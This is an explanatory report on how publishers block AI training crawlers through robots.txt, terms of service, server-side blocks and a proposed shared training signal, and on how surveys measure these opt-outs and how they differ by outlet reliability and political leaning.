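# Publisher opt-outs from AI crawlers and how they change web training data

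## How websites refuse AI crawlers and how web pages become training data

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text, much of it from the web. AI companies and web archives collect this text with crawlers, which are named programs that fetch web pages automatically. A website's owner can refuse them with an opt-out, which is any statement, whether in a machine-readable file, the site's terms of service or another signal, that AI developers may not use the site's content. Opt-outs aimed at AI became common after August 2023, when OpenAI announced that site owners could block its crawler, GPTBot, through robots.txt, a file that websites had used since the 1990s to direct search engines. Before then, according to the marketing news site PPC Land, OpenAI had never published a way for a site to keep its pages out of a training set. This makes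 August 2023 the natural starting point for before-and-after comparisons.

In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) found that 55% of news outlets rated high for factual reporting refused GPTBot, compared with about 4% of outlets rated low. The worry is that developers who train on the remaining pages will use fewer careful news reports and relatively more partisan ones, and that their models' answers will shift accordingly. But a crawler may ignore the refusal, the developer may get the article from another source, a filter may have discarded the article anyway, or the change may be too small, in a very large body of text, to affect the model's answers. Testing these possibilities requires knowing what site owners write when they refuse a crawler and what happens to a page afterwards.

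### The robots.txt file

A robots.txt file sits at the root of a website, at an address such as example.com/robots.txt, where anyone can read it. It lists the pages that automated visitors may and may not fetch, and compliance is voluntary. The convention dates from 1994 and became a formal internet standard in 2022. A newspaper's file might look like this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: CCBot
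Disallow: /

User-agent: ClaudeBot
Disallow: /archive/

User-agent: *
Disallow: /search
```

Each "User-agent" line names a crawler, and the "Disallow" lines beneath it list the paths it should stay out of. A lone slash stands for the whole site, so the file fully blocks GPTBot and CCBot, the crawler for the non-profit web archive Common Crawl. Anthropic, an AI company, runs ClaudeBot, which may fetch today's news but not the archive. The asterisk marks a catch-all rule for every crawler the file does not name. A named crawler follows only the rules under its own name, so ClaudeBot may fetch this newspaper's search pages even though an unnamed crawler may not.

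Refusals are hard to count because a site can block GPTBot by name or block all crawlers with a catch-all rule that never mentions AI. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 64% of the robots.txt files on the world's million most visited websites contained only catch-all rules. A search for "GPTBot" would miss a refusal made through a catch-all rule, while a count of every "Disallow" line would include sites that only keep robots out of their search pages. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) address this by sorting sites into four groups for each crawler: no file, no restriction, some paths disallowed, and everything disallowed. Anthropic asks owners to repeat a block on every subdomain, so a publisher that blocks only its main site may leave its blog open without noticing.

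Robots.txt also limits owners to allowing or disallowing access by crawler name and path. Chowdhury (2026), in *terms.txt*, a proposal for a more expressive file, points out that an owner cannot use robots.txt to distinguish training from other uses, set a price, or check that a visitor calling itself GPTBot really is GPTBot.

### Training crawlers, retrieval crawlers and Google-Extended

A rule can only name a crawler, so a site owner can refuse one use and permit another only if the operator has given each use its own name. OpenAI's GPTBot gathers text that may go into training, its OAI-SearchBot finds pages for ChatGPT's search results, and its ChatGPT-User fetches a page when a user's question requires it. OpenAI treats the settings for GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot as independent, so a newspaper can refuse to supply training text and still appear in ChatGPT's search results. Anthropic divides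 the work the same way among ClaudeBot, Claude-SearchBot and Claude-User.

GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot are training crawlers. Retrieval crawlers build a search index or fetch pages to answer a user's live question, and publishers block them somewhat less often. Only the blocks on training crawlers affect what goes into a training corpus.

Operators disagree about whether robots.txt should govern fetches that a user requests. Anthropic lets site owners block Claude-User through robots.txt. OpenAI now warns that the rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User; it dropped its earlier commitment to follow them on 9 December 2025, according to PPC Land's *openai revises chatgpt crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. Google states that its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore robots.txt.

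Retrieval and training are not fully separate, either. If a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti note that if a chatbot's provider trains on its users' conversations, an article from a site that blocked GPTBot but not ChatGPT-User can enter the training data as part of a conversation.

Google describes Google-Extended as a control token, which site owners can block in robots.txt as they would a crawler, although no crawler has that name. Google's ordinary crawlers fetch the page either way, and the token governs what Google may then do with the text, including whether it may train future Gemini models on it. Blocking the token does not affect a site's place in Google Search. Liu and colleagues list Apple's Applebot-Extended as the same sort of token. A site owner who blocks GPTBot can check the server's logs to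 see whether it stays away, but logs can't show whether Google honors a block on Google-Extended, because the token has no crawler of its own. Outsiders must rely on Google's assurance that the refusal took effect.

A newer option lets site owners state a preference about AI training without naming each company's crawler. On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted a draft for a shared training signal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. The owner writes an ordinary robots.txt group addressed to `__usage_ai-training` instead of a crawler. Anthropic has begun to honour it, though a rule that names ClaudeBot still takes priority. Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out* reports that OpenAI plans to honour the signal within months, Microsoft from 1 February 2027 and Google in early 2027. The signal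 expresses a preference about how pages are used and does not stop any crawler from fetching them. Catch-all rules never match it, so files already online when the draft appeared expressed no preference under it. Researchers who count only crawler names will miss owners who switch to the signal.

### Refusals outside robots.txt

*IAB AI-CONTROL Workshop Report* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) divides publishers' methods into declarative ones, which state a preference, and active ones, which keep crawlers out. Robots.txt and terms of service are both declarative, but terms of service can make distinctions that robots.txt cannot, such as permitting personal reading but not building a competing product. Business Insider reported in 2024 that The New York Times prohibits use of its content for purposes including "the development of any software, machine learning, artificial intelligence (AI)".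 The Times put that wording in its robots.txt file, where lawyers can read it but crawlers skip it because their software looks only for rules.

In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) compared sites' terms of service with their robots.txt files and found that the two frequently disagree. They add that most automatic crawlers ignore the terms in practice, though the terms may help a publisher in court. A researcher therefore has to choose which kind of refusal to count. Terms are the better guide to what publishers want, while robots.txt better predicts what a compliant crawler will skip. The choice makes a large difference to the result. In April 2024, terms of service restricted 45% of the text in one widely used corpus, while robots.txt fully blocked about 5%.

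In server-side blocking, the site's server, or a company that handles its traffic, recognises a crawler by its name, network address or behaviour and refuses to deliver the page. Liu and colleagues describe the possible responses: an error code, a test that only a human should pass, or fake content. Such a block can stop a crawler that ignores robots.txt. Much of this blocking now happens by default. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than a fifth of the web, set 15 September 2026 as the date when it would start blocking training crawlers from pages with advertising on all newly registered sites, unless the owner chose otherwise. A survey of robots.txt files will not detect these blocks, so it will record a blocked site as open if the site's file contains no matching rule. Anthropic advises against relying on blocked network addresses alone, because a crawler that cannot reach the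 site cannot read its robots.txt file.

Publishers have many other ways to opt out. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news industry's technical body, IPTC, lists thirteen recommended techniques. Some are rarely used. Liu and colleagues checked 10,000 leading sites for the "noai" tag, a marker that an owner can place in a page's code, and found it on 17.

### From a news article to a model

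Suppose a regional newspaper publishes an article on a council election. Outsiders can best observe how the article reaches a language model when it goes through Common Crawl.

CCBot works from a list of candidate addresses that Common Crawl sorts by website and divides among its servers. If the newspaper's robots.txt file blocks CCBot, the crawler will stop crawling the site, according to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*. If the file allows CCBot, the crawler may still never fetch this article, because Common Crawl takes a random selection of pages from each site and seldom the whole site. One missing article is therefore not evidence of a block. To detect a block, a study has to compare many pages from the same site, or the same site over time.

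Common Crawl then stores the page on Amazon's servers, where anyone can download it for free. The archive goes back to 2008 and holds hundreds of billions of pages. Common Crawl deliberately does not clean it, so it contains menus, advertisements, duplicate pages and a lot of junk.

Next, a corpus builder prepares part of the archive for training by stripping out page code, removing duplicates, selecting languages and discarding text that looks poor in quality. The election report may be removed at this point for reasons unrelated to any opt-out. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite earlier research in which such filters disproportionately removed text from and about minorities, so filtering can skew a corpus even when no publisher opts out.

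Longpre and colleagues audited three of the best-known public corpora built in this way:

| Corpus | Builder | Dates of the crawls | Web domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Google | April 2019 | 15.9 million |
| RefinedWeb | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | 2008 to February 2023 | 33.2 million |
| Dolma | Allen Institute for AI | May 2020 to June 2023 | 45.2 million |

All three stop short of August 2023. No rule that a publisher wrote in response to OpenAI's announcement can have removed a word from any of them. When Longpre and colleagues report that a share of C4 is now restricted, they mean that a builder who respected today's rules could not collect that text again; the text itself is still in C4. Their measure, restricted tokens, is the share of a corpus that comes from sites which fully block at least one of the AI organisations they studied. (A token is the unit in which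 developers count text, roughly three quarters of an English word.)

Researchers need a corpus that continues past 2023 to see whether text has gone missing. The usual choice is FineWeb, a cleaned English selection from Common Crawl built by the AI company Hugging Face. It is divided by crawl date, so researchers can compare the 2020 portion with the 2025 portion. To make its educational subset, FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face had a language model score half a million snippets for educational quality, then trained a smaller model to imitate those scores. The smaller model graded the rest of the text from 0 to 5, and Hugging Face included text that scored 3 or more.

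Finally, a developer mixes the corpus with other material, such as books and encyclopedias, and trains a model on the result. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti put the share of filtered Common Crawl text at over 80% of the training corpora of GPT-3 and Llama, influential earlier models from OpenAI and Meta. The New York Times, in its lawsuit against OpenAI, gave 60% for GPT-3. Both figures can be right because OpenAI sampled the smaller collections more often than their size would suggest. Such weighting lets a developer reduce or increase the effect of any change in the web text. Developers also run their own crawlers. Text that GPTBot or ClaudeBot collects goes straight to the crawler's operator, into collections that outsiders cannot inspect. If a newspaper blocks CCBot but not GPTBot, OpenAI can still collect its pages directly.

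An opt-out in robots.txt or on the server applies when a crawler tries to fetch a page. Anthropic says a block on ClaudeBot covers a site's "future materials". A block added in 2024 does not affect a copy of an article that CCBot made in 2021, the corpora built from that copy, or a finished model. Publishers have also tried to get existing copies deleted. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the trade body Digital Content Next demanded that Common Crawl delete members' articles from its archive. Common Crawl had earlier agreed to remove The New York Times's articles, but The Atlantic found them still available. Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, answered that the organisation responds promptly to such requests and had never said removal was instantaneous or complete.

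Corpus builders and developers could also remove text they already hold if it comes from sites that now object. Robots.txt doesn't require this, and doing so would affect a large amount of text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found in a sample of FineWeb-Edu that over 20% of the text CCBot had collected before 2024 came from sites that, by August 2025, barred CCBot from those same pages.

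## Counting the restrictions, from the 2024 audit to late 2026

Published figures for the share of websites that restrict AI crawlers vary widely, depending on which sites, crawlers and rules researchers count. One survey found restrictions on 3.4% of a random sample of sites, while another found them on 94% of a group of large publishers. Longpre and colleagues carried out what they believe was the first large audit to track these restrictions over time. Their procedure is a useful starting point because every later survey changes some part of it.

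### How the 2024 audit worked

The three corpora in the audit, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, draw on tens of millions of web domains, too many to inspect, so Longpre and colleagues took two samples. For the first, they took the 2,000 domains with the most tokens in each corpus, which came to about 3,950 domains because the lists overlap. For the second, they drew 10,000 domains at random from the 10.1 million that appear in all three corpora, bringing the total to roughly 14,000. They acknowledge that a domain found in all three may be more widely used, or of higher quality, than a typical small site.

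A live website shows only its current rules, so the team used the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of old web pages, to find earlier ones. They gathered monthly copies of each site's homepage, robots.txt file and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024, and excluded sites whose pages they could not get from the Wayback Machine.

The 2024 audit graded how strictly each site's robots.txt file restricted each crawler, from no file at all, to blocking some directories, to blocking the whole site. It covered the crawlers of five AI developers (Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Meta) and two non-profit archives whose collections developers have used for training (Common Crawl and the Internet Archive). Software sorted the sites' terms of service by whether they forbade crawling, AI use or both, and by whether they barred commercial or competing uses.

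The last step was to calculate restricted tokens, here the text from sites that fully blocked at least one of the seven organisations. For the largest sources the team could add up the tokens directly. For the millions of sites they had not inspected, they assumed that the random sample was typical. In essence the estimate for a whole corpus is a weighted average:

restricted share = *h* × *r*(large) + (1 − *h*) × *r*(small)

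Here *h* is the largest sources' share of the corpus's tokens, and the two *r* terms are the restricted shares among large and small sources. Suppose that large sources supply 10% of a corpus and that 25% of their text is restricted, compared with 3% of the text from other sources. The restricted share of the whole corpus is then 2.5% plus 2.7%, or about 5%, so the same audit can report 25% for the largest sources and about 5% for the corpus.

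### What the audit found

In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens in the three corpora came from sites that fully blocked one of the seven organisations. By April 2024, the share was 5–7%. Among the largest sources, the share rose over a year from under 3% to 20–33%, depending on the corpus. Most of the newly closed sites had already blocked crawlers from some directories, and they tightened their robots.txt files soon after OpenAI introduced GPTBot and Google introduced Google-Extended.

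Blocks on OpenAI's crawlers account for most of the audit's headline figure. Sites that fully blocked them supplied 25.9% of the tokens from C4's largest sources. The figure was 13.3% for both Anthropic and Common Crawl, 9.8% for Google's AI token, and 4.1% for Meta. An estimate of how much will disappear from a corpus built on Common Crawl should therefore start from about 13%, roughly half the figure that the audit's summary gives for C4's largest sources.

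Some of the difference between companies probably arises because site owners struggle to keep up with crawler names. Longpre and colleagues suggest that many owners who left Cohere and Meta out of their robots.txt files did not know about those companies' crawlers or could not keep the files current. They also found that 4.5% of sites blocked "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web", names that Anthropic does not recognise as its own, without blocking ClaudeBot, so those owners had evidently tried and failed to refuse Anthropic.

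Terms of service restricted a much larger share of the data than robots.txt did, at 45% of C4 and up to 55% across the three corpora, but these estimates are far less certain. In a separate table, the team put C4 at 43.2%, plus or minus 15 points, and RefinedWeb at 52.8%, plus or minus 30. The robots.txt estimate for C4 was 5.0%, plus or minus 1.5. Not all of the 45% is a response to AI, since it includes general bans on automated crawling, and terms that mention generative AI became common only in 2024.

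Many sites had terms of service that did not match their robots.txt files. Some forbade crawling in their terms but had no robots.txt file, and others had a restrictive file but no matching terms. Longpre and colleagues put these groups at 35.1% and 20.3%. The first figure is hard to reconcile with their finding that almost all of C4's largest sources had a robots.txt file by 2024, unless the two results use different denominators. The evidence that mismatches exist is therefore stronger than the evidence for how common they are.

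The team also extrapolated their curves to forecast that another 2–4% of all tokens, and another 7–11% of tokens from the largest sources, would become fully restricted by April 2025. The later surveys described below can't confirm or refute this forecast because they count sites instead of tokens.

### How three choices change the headline

The choices are easier to see in an invented example, where a corpus has 100 million tokens from ten sites and the only two crawlers are GPTBot and CCBot.

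| Site | Tokens (millions) | Blocks GPTBot | Blocks CCBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | 30 | Yes | Yes |
| Magazine | 20 | Yes | No |
| Encyclopedia | 12 | No | No |
| Shop | 8 | No | No |
| Small blog | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Five other small sites | 25 (5 each) | No | No |

A researcher can count sites or tokens, include every site or only the four largest, and require a block on at least one crawler or on both. The same ten files then give eight different answers:

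| What the researcher counts | At least one crawler blocked | Both crawlers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All sites, by site | 30% | 20% |
| All sites, by tokens | 55% | 35% |
| Four largest, by site | 50% | 25% |
| Four largest, by tokens | 71% | 43% |

All eight figures are correct. Counting sites shows how many owners object, and counting tokens shows how much text their objections cover. The right-hand column measures text that no compliant developer could collect, while the left-hand column includes text that some developers can still get. A researcher who wants to know what one company loses should count only the blocks on that company's crawler instead of using either column.

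In the 2024 audit, Longpre and colleagues counted by site and found restrictive robots.txt files on 38.4% of the hundred largest sources, 26.5% of the largest two thousand and 3.4% of the random sample. Weighted by tokens, 5.0% of the whole of C4 was restricted.

### Surveys since the audit

The broadest later count covers the million websites that Chrome users visit most. In September 2025 Bouchaud and Ramaciotti fetched these sites' robots.txt files and found that 10.6% fully blocked GPTBot, 9.5% CCBot, 9.1% ClaudeBot and 8.9% Google-Extended. As a baseline, 4.0% blocked Googlebot, the crawler for Google Search. Owners who block even Google Search are probably refusing robots in general, so perhaps six or seven percentage points of GPTBot's rate reflect objections to AI in particular.

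Popular sites block more often. GPTBot's blocking rate was 10.6% across the full million sites, 13.4% among the top hundred thousand and 25.2% among the top thousand. This ranking is based on visits, whereas Longpre and colleagues ranked sites by how much text they supplied to a corpus. A shop with millions of customers but little text would rank high by visits and low by text.

News sites block AI crawlers far more often than the web as a whole. *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* (Tobitt, 2026) reports a January 2026 count of almost 100 leading British and American news sites by Buzzstream, a digital PR platform. Of these sites, 79% blocked at least one of six training crawlers and 71% blocked retrieval crawlers. Only nine of the 50 biggest sites allowed CCBot, a much higher refusal rate than the 9.5% across the web. Buzzstream's six names include anthropic-ai,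 which Anthropic's real crawler does not recognise, so the count can include blocks that have no effect on that crawler.

The share of publishers that restrict AI crawlers depends on what counts as a restriction. For *robots.txt as strategic intent*, the consultancy FT Strategies saved the robots.txt files of 70 large publishers on 14 July 2026. If catch-all rules count, 66 of them (94%) restricted some AI crawler in some way. Sixty had a restriction that named an AI crawler, 57 fully blocked at least one, and 39 (56%) fully blocked GPTBot. Only 16 blocked OAI-SearchBot, and 23 blocked GPTBot while allowing OAI-SearchBot at least partial access, a split that FT Strategies calls the market's emerging default. The consultancy picked the 70 to show a range of practices and warns that they do not represent the news industry.

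IPTC, which tracks about 500 publishers worldwide, reports lower rates, with 41.3% blocking CCBot and 38.1% blocking GPTBot. Of these publishers, 50.9% block none of the 63 AI crawlers IPTC follows, while 24.2% block more than twenty. Publishers who object to AI tend to block many crawlers, and relatively few refuse only one or two companies.

IPTC kept publishers that turned its own crawler away, since it could still read their robots.txt files, and left out only those it could not reach at all. Taking likely blockers out of both the blocker count and the total lowers the blocking rate, although IPTC says on its page that dropping the publishers that refused its crawler would raise every percentage. The effect could be large either way, and few short news reports on blocking mention how the survey handled such sites.

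### Why the figures do not form a trend line

Arranged by date, the counts look like a time series:

| Date | Sites | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 106 largest UK and US news sites | At least one AI crawler blocked | 58% |
| April 2024 | All sources of C4, by tokens | At least one of seven organisations blocked | 5% |
| September 2025 | Million most visited sites | GPTBot blocked | 10.6% |
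| January 2026 | Almost 100 leading UK and US news sites | At least one of six training crawlers blocked | 79% |
| July 2026 | 70 selected publishers | GPTBot blocked | 56% |
| 2026, running tracker | About 500 publishers worldwide | GPTBot blocked | 38% |

The figures in the last column would vary even if no publisher had changed its policy. The 79% is higher than the 56% mainly because it counts publishers that block any of six crawlers, while the 56% counts only those that block GPTBot. In FT Strategies' sample, 81% of publishers fully blocked at least one AI crawler, which is close to Buzzstream's 79%.

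The two most comparable counts both appeared in the trade publication Press Gazette. It found 61 of 106 large news sites (58%) blocking at least one AI crawler in February 2024, and two years later it published Buzzstream's figure of 79%. Both counts cover the biggest British and American news sites, and an increase of about 20 points is plausible. But the lists of sites differ, and the lists of crawlers may too. The share of sites blocking at least one crawler also tends to rise as companies launch new crawlers, because publishers have more of them to block.

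Measuring a trend requires counting the same sites and crawlers by the same rule at every date. The 2024 audit does this up to April 2024. For later dates, the closest match is a series that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti built from robots.txt files stored in Common Crawl's periodic releases. In that series, blocks on GPTBot rose after the summer of 2023 and kept rising into 2025, while blocks on Googlebot stayed flat, which rules out a general turn against crawlers as the explanation. Common Crawl had valid files for only about 409,000 of the million sites in an average release, and not necessarily the same ones each time. The direction of change since 2023 is well supported, but no comparable series covers 2026.

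### Default blocks and allowlists

Until 2025, a block usually meant that someone at the site had chosen it. Now a site may block AI crawlers even if its owner has never thought about AI training. According to *AI giants promise publishers new way to block some scraping*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, Cloudflare has blocked AI bots by default on new customers' sites since July 2025, more than a year before its September 2026 rule for pages with advertising.

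With default blocking, a count of restricted sites no longer measures only deliberate choices. A newspaper that lists thirty crawlers by name has chosen to block them, while a new gardening blog on Cloudflare may just have accepted the default settings. If defaults spread, blocking should become less concentrated among publishers with lawyers and technical staff, and the text missing from training data should look more like the web in general. No survey described here measures this shift directly, because robots.txt does not show server-side blocks.

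Measuring server-side blocks requires a different test, such as requesting a page twice, once as an ordinary browser and once under the name GPTBot, and comparing the responses. The result is ambiguous, because a server that checks network addresses may reject the researcher as an impostor while admitting the real GPTBot.

Reuters, Time and People Inc. have taken another route and adopted allowlists. A conventional blocklist admits every crawler except those it names, and an allowlist refuses every crawler except those it names. In robots.txt a minimal version looks like this:

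```
User-agent: Googlebot
Allow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /
```

This file blocks GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot without naming them, so a search for their names would miss it. It also blocks crawlers that do not exist yet, so the publisher does not have to update a list each time a company launches one. A survey can catch such blocks by checking what the whole file allows each crawler to fetch. It should also report separately how many blocks come from rules that name a crawler, as FT Strategies did with its figures of 66 and 60.

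Allowlists also block crawlers unrelated to AI companies. Longpre and colleagues had already observed in 2024 that many sites blocked all robots because naming so many AI crawlers took too much effort. University researchers and archivists lost access along with the AI developers the site owners meant to block.

### The shared training signal of October 2026

The shared signal, `__usage_ai-training`, can make exceptions for parts of a site. An example from Kevin Kelley's draft, which Search Engine Journal reproduces, refuses training on everything except the press kit:

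```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

Kelley took the meaning of "AI training" from a separate draft, Keller and Thomson's *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (2026). The term covers any use of content to change the learned parameters of a generative model, which are the numbers it adjusts during training. It excludes models that only classify or rank things, such as spam filters. OpenAI's promise may be narrower. Its *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* refers to "foundational generative AI training", and TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* points out that this sounds more limited than Kelley's definition. OpenAI's wording could, for instance, still allow later specialised training, although the company has not said so.

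The companies have also attached different consequences to the same lines:

| Company | When | What it has promised |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Has begun | To honour the signal, though full support across its services will take time |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | To honour the signal and keep its existing crawler controls |
| Microsoft | From 1 February 2027 | To honour the signal for training, with a separate control for AI answers |
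| Google | 2027 | To treat the signal as a block on Google-Extended, unless the site has a rule for Google-Extended |
| Meta | No date | Support for the idea, but no commitment to honour it |

Google's choice may remove publishers from Gemini's answers even if they use the shared signal only to refuse training. This is because Google-Extended also controls grounding in Gemini Apps, which means supplying web pages to the model while it answers a question. Google's *Changelog* for its crawler documentation includes a 30 October note that the company intends to support the signal, and records the addition of a page explaining Google-Extended on 24 November.

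Schwartz (2026) reports in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* that a site can refuse training, grounding or both and still appear in Bing's search results. But after 1 March 2027, Microsoft will stop recognising two older page tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as ways to limit AI use. A site that keeps its old tags and does nothing else will then go from refusing AI use to permitting it. Researchers who track those tags will not see this change, because the page's code will stay the same.

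The proposal has no official standing. Anyone may submit an individual draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and people submit over 1,000 a year, according to Cooper (2026) in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*. Kelley's draft will expire on 3 May 2027 unless someone revises it. The IETF's working group on AI preferences had already adopted two other drafts, the vocabulary and a method for writing such preferences in robots.txt. Cooper thinks many existing crawlers could read Kelley's version sooner because it reuses the ordinary robots.txt format. She also thinks it might become the standard in practice, whatever the IETF decides, because the largest search and AI companies support it.

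SPUR is a coalition of publishers that works on AI standards. Its technical lead, Alex Springer, argues in Digiday's *WTF is the AI training opt-out policy token?* that the companies used their combined influence to impose an unreviewed draft that falls far short of what publishers need. Springer also objects to opt-outs in principle, because a publisher that does nothing appears to have agreed to training. SPUR wants developers to obtain direct permission instead.

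On the second point, the draft is more neutral than its critics suggest. Under its terms, a file without the signal expresses no preference, which is different from consent. Microsoft, however, says it will allow training by default until a publisher changes the setting. Springer's complaint therefore applies most strongly to how companies intend to treat a missing signal, and revising the draft alone would not resolve it.

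Others doubt that the signal will achieve much. Cooper regrets that it has no counterpart for search that would let a site write "search: yes, training: no" in one place. Paul Bannister of Raptive, a media company, told Digiday that none of the companies has promised to stop using Common Crawl or data from third-party scrapers. The number of sites that adopt the signal may therefore not predict what a corpus contains, because a page can reach a developer through an archive whose crawler the signal does not stop.

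Adoption is uncertain too. Cloudflare's Content Signals Policy, an earlier attempt to separate the uses of a page, gave owners a robots.txt line for saying yes or no to each of search, AI training and AI answers. Digiday's *Cloudflare updates robots.txt for the AI era* described it as a way past the file's blunt yes-or-no choice. IPTC's *robots.txt — Content-Signal* found the line on 21 of 502 publishers' sites, or 4.2%. IPTC's tracker found only nine publishers with a TDMRep file, a format designed with European copyright law in mind, and three with an ai.txt file. The shared signal has stronger backing than any of these, but publishers who already block thirty crawlers by name have little reason to adopt it quickly.

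For a few years, surveys will have to check for both crawler names and usage signals, and decide how to treat conflicts between them. Anthropic and Google let rules for ClaudeBot and Google-Extended override the signal, but as of 30 October, OpenAI had not explained how it would treat a file that permits GPTBot but refuses training through the signal. Simply adding the new signal to the old list of blocks will miscount some sites, so researchers should report the two kinds of refusal separately until the companies' rules are clear.

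### Blocks on the Internet Archive

More than 340 local news sites now limit the Internet Archive's access to their pages. Longpre and colleagues found that some sites restricted non-profit archives to prevent AI developers from downloading their articles from those archives. In April 2024, sites that fully blocked the Internet Archive supplied 3.2% of the tokens from C4's largest sources. IPTC's tracker now shows about 11% of publishers blocking each of the Archive's two listed crawlers, but this figure is not comparable with the 3.2% because it measures publishers rather than tokens.

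These blocks damage the record that audits depend on. Longpre and colleagues reconstructed eight years of rules from Wayback Machine copies and left out sites that had no copies there. When a site blocks the Archive, future researchers may lose its later robots.txt files and terms of service, even if the older copies survive.

The losses are unlikely to be random, since a publisher that blocks the Archive out of concern about AI probably blocks AI crawlers too. If 40 of 100 news sites block GPTBot and ten of those 40 are also missing from the Archive, a researcher who drops the missing sites will find 30 blockers among 90 sites and report 33% instead of 40%. If more sites block the Archive each year, the error will grow, and a real increase in blocking could look like a plateau.

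Common Crawl is a partial substitute. Its crawler, CCBot, has to read a site's robots.txt file before it can obey it, and Common Crawl stores dated copies of these files. It is less useful for terms of service, which are on ordinary pages that CCBot may not fetch. It is safer for researchers to save the files themselves on a fixed schedule. FT Strategies did this for its 70 publishers, so a later study could check those publishers' rules on 14 July 2026 without either archive.

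## Which publishers block and which stay open

The share of news sites that block AI crawlers varies greatly by type of outlet. Two academic studies that compare types of outlet both use ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a private website whose reviewers rate news sources by hand for political leaning and factual reporting.

### Blocking by reliability and political leaning

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected the robots.txt files of 3,668 outlets with MBFC ratings. Overall, 34.2% of the outlets blocked GPTBot, but the rate depended heavily on the rating:

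| MBFC rating | Outlets that block GPTBot |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |

Outlets that MBFC rates high for reliability block AI crawlers much more often than those it rates mixed or low. The blocking rate falls by 47 percentage points from high to mixed, but by fewer than five from mixed to low.

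Politically neutral outlets block about three times as often as left-leaning ones and 14 times as often as right-leaning ones. The accuracy and leaning halves of the table may largely describe the same outlets, because a site that MBFC places far to one side may also get a poor grade for accuracy. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report each rating separately, so we can't tell from their figures whether accurate right-leaning outlets block as often as accurate neutral ones.

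A smaller count found a similar pattern for reliability but not for the left. Pressing Issues' *Biased and Bogus Sources Are Powering AI*, an article by the co-head of the advocacy group Free Press, summarises a PSG Consulting report on more than 150 websites. High-factual outlets were about 50% accessible to AI crawlers, while very low-factual ones were about 90% accessible. Far-right sites were nearly 80% accessible. Centre-left sites were the least accessible, at under 40%, and the typical centre-left outlet blocked all seven crawlers that PSG considered most important.

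Both results can be right if Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's neutral group includes many centre-left newspapers, or if PSG picked bigger titles. Right-leaning publishers have a low blocking rate in both counts, while the position of the left depends on how each study defines its political groups. The article also concludes that language models are disproportionately trained on right-leaning and unreliable sources. That goes further than the data, which show only what crawlers are allowed to fetch.

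### Blocking by audience

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's second test classifies domains by who shares them, not by reviewers' opinions. It uses a scale that Robertson and colleagues published in 2018. They linked half a million Twitter accounts to US voter registration records and recorded which websites those users shared. A domain scores −1 if only registered Democrats shared it, +1 if only registered Republicans did, and 0 if equal proportions of both did. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti call a domain hyperpartisan if it scores −0.5 or lower, or 0.5 or higher, and balanced if it falls in between.

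Robots.txt files were available for about 15,200 domains on this scale. Among them, 18.5% of the balanced domains blocked GPTBot, compared with 7.3% of the hyperpartisan left and 7.0% of the hyperpartisan right. Balanced domains still block more often than hyperpartisan ones, but the gap between left and right has almost disappeared.

One likely reason is that many of these domains are not news outlets. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for word pairs that occur together unusually often in text from hyperpartisan domains. On the left, the pairs included "Student" with "Yale", "Grants" with "NIH" and "Union" with "Workers", which suggests universities and trade unions. On the right, they included "Christ" with "Jesus" and "Faith" with "God", which suggests churches and ministries. Whatever their visitors' politics, organisations like these want to be read and have little to sell to an AI company.

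The balanced group is also very broad. If the score is the difference between the two parties' sharing rates divided by their sum, which fits the scale's end points, then 0.5 means that one party shares a domain three times as often as the other. A newspaper that Democrats share twice as often as Republicans would score about −0.33 and count as balanced, even if MBFC calls it left-leaning. Counting such newspapers as balanced would remove some of the heaviest blockers from the left-leaning group. The paper tests neither explanation, but together they make it unsurprising that a difference among rated news outlets does not appear across websites in general.

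On the audience scale, 2.6% of balanced domains and 3.0% of skewed ones blocked CCBot in September 2022, before any of the publicity about GPTBot. In 2025, balanced domains blocked CCBot much more often than skewed ones, a pattern similar to that for GPTBot. The gap opened after 2022 because balanced sites changed their policies and most partisan sites did not.

### Reputable and misinformation sites since 2023

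*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compares sites from the two ends of MBFC's range. The 3,369 reputable sites had high or very high marks for factual reporting, high credibility, and a label such as "Least Biased", "Left-Center" or "Right-Center". The 710 misinformation sites had low or very low marks and the label "Questionable Source" or "Conspiracy-Pseudoscience". The comparison leaves out outlets with mixed marks and accurate outlets with a strong political slant, so the contrast should be sharper than it would be among news sites as a whole.

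The team checked how each site's robots.txt file treated 63 AI crawlers. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable sites and 9.1% of the misinformation sites fully blocked at least one of these crawlers. Misinformation sites were much more likely to have no file. If every working site without a file counts as open, the rates fall to 57.8% and 6.7%.

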